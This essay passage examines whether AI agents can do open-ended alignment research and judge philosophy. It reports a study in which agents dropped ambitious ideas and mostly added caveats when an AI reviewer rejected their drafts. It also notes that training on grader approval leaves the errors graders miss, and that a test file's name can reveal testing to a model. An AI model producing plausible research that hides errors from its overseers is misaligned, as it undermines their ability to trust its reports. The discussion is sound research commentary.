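Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

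The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data, then concluded that none could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this "proof by example".

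The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when the researchers repeated one experiment with a different model, that model failed in similar ways.

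| Task | What showed whether it had worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce ten known faults in small models | Benchmarks, including some the agents never saw | Improvement on all ten |
| Write the code and run the experiments for two papers | The programs ran and produced data | Completed with almost no help |
| Answer the two papers' research questions | Judgement of experts who had spent months on them | Both papers rejected |
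| Decide whether a much more capable system is safe | Only indirect evidence before people use it | Neither study attempted this |

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who wrote *The Case Against AI Control Research*, worries about the safety decision. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he thinks disaster typically comes from "slop", or plausible but wrong research, rather than from AI systems that scheme against people. A comment on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes his scenario, in which a laboratory adopts a false solution to alignment, speeds up its system's self-improvement and discovers the mistake too late. Wentworth expects that a test of whether an AI system is solving hard problems or producing slop would measure something else, because he thinks tests usually do so in fields that people don't yet understand deeply.

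The experts in Kirgis's experiment could see what was wrong with the agents' papers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why later mistakes may be harder to see. If developers train a system to produce research that human graders approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones graders miss. A system may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

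Research by copies of one system may also share hidden assumptions, so ten papers concluding that a new system is safe may be little better evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that releasing the system to find out whether the papers are wrong would not be safe.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks AI systems could first do a great deal of experimental research, including research on how to judge conceptual work. Researchers might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals and found very different figures. Choosing between them required thinking about what each one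 measured. Carlsmith accepts that scientists have to interpret their results, but points out that they can often test an interpretation with another experiment.

The action threshold varies across this research. A training method that fails on a small model wastes half an hour of computing, so developers can reasonably try one that will probably fail. Wrongly deciding that a very capable system is safe could be impossible to reverse, so developers would need a much higher probability that the system is safe before acting. An argument they cannot test is unlikely to justify a probability that high.

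### Philosophy and ethics

Philosophy is harder still, because it has no benchmark to improve on and often no later event that would settle a question. The computer scientist Wei Dai has long argued that nobody knows how to check philosophical progress because nobody understands what philosophical reasoning is. Logicians can state exactly what makes a proof valid and scientists can compare a theory's predictions with observations, but philosophers have no comparable account of what makes an answer right, and their debates can continue indefinitely. Dai therefore fears that AI will speed up technology more than the wisdom people need to use it.

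Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. Developers could use this agreement to train a system to write excellent philosophy. But two excellent papers can defend opposite conclusions, so the system might learn to argue well without becoming more likely to be right.

Suppose a system with an outstanding record in science outputs the claim that a world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a world of ten billion people who flourish. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of claim the Repugnant Conclusion. The claim follows if the best world is the one with the most total welfare. If a flourishing life counts as 100 and a life barely worth living counts as 1, the larger population has a total welfare of two trillion and the smaller one has one trillion.

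Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from its premises, but people could still respond by rejecting a premise. Suppose the argument has four premises, and people give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 40 percent, so they should give the conclusion at least a 60 percent chance. If they were 95 percent sure beforehand that the conclusion was false, their beliefs conflict and they have to change something. The proof doesn't show whether they should change their minds about the conclusion or about one of the premises.

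Their revulsion is some evidence against the conclusion, but not strong evidence. Some people were right to be repelled by clever arguments for forced sterilisation, but many were also once repelled by the idea of women voting, and they were wrong. The system's success in science is also only weak evidence that its moral judgement is good.

The action threshold is also hard to apply because people need to know what counts as a gain or a loss before they can calculate it. Creating the larger population would be an enormous gain if total welfare is all that matters, but a disaster on many other moral views. A malfunctioning machine could also make almost any action look worthwhile by exaggerating the gain. With the loss L at 1,000, raising the gain G from 10 to a million lowers the threshold from 99 percent to 0.1 percent. People should therefore not take their estimate of the gain from the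 output they are assessing.

People can still investigate the factual parts of a moral claim and look for steps that make sense on several moral views. If a machine reported that the suffering of farmed fish outweighs every human interest, people could test whether fish behave as if they feel pain, and could pay for less painful methods of slaughter. They could do both without accepting the machine's whole conclusion. In Parfit's case, they could avoid decisions that would permanently rule out a larger population, without pushing anyone into poverty to create one. As with the machine that improved society, later approval would be weak evidence that an irreversible change was right.

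Such caution can do harm if the machine is right. A slaveholding society that waited for its philosophers to agree would have kept people enslaved in the meantime. When a moral claim concerns serious harm to others, people have reason to take easy, reversible steps early, even if they think the claim is probably false.
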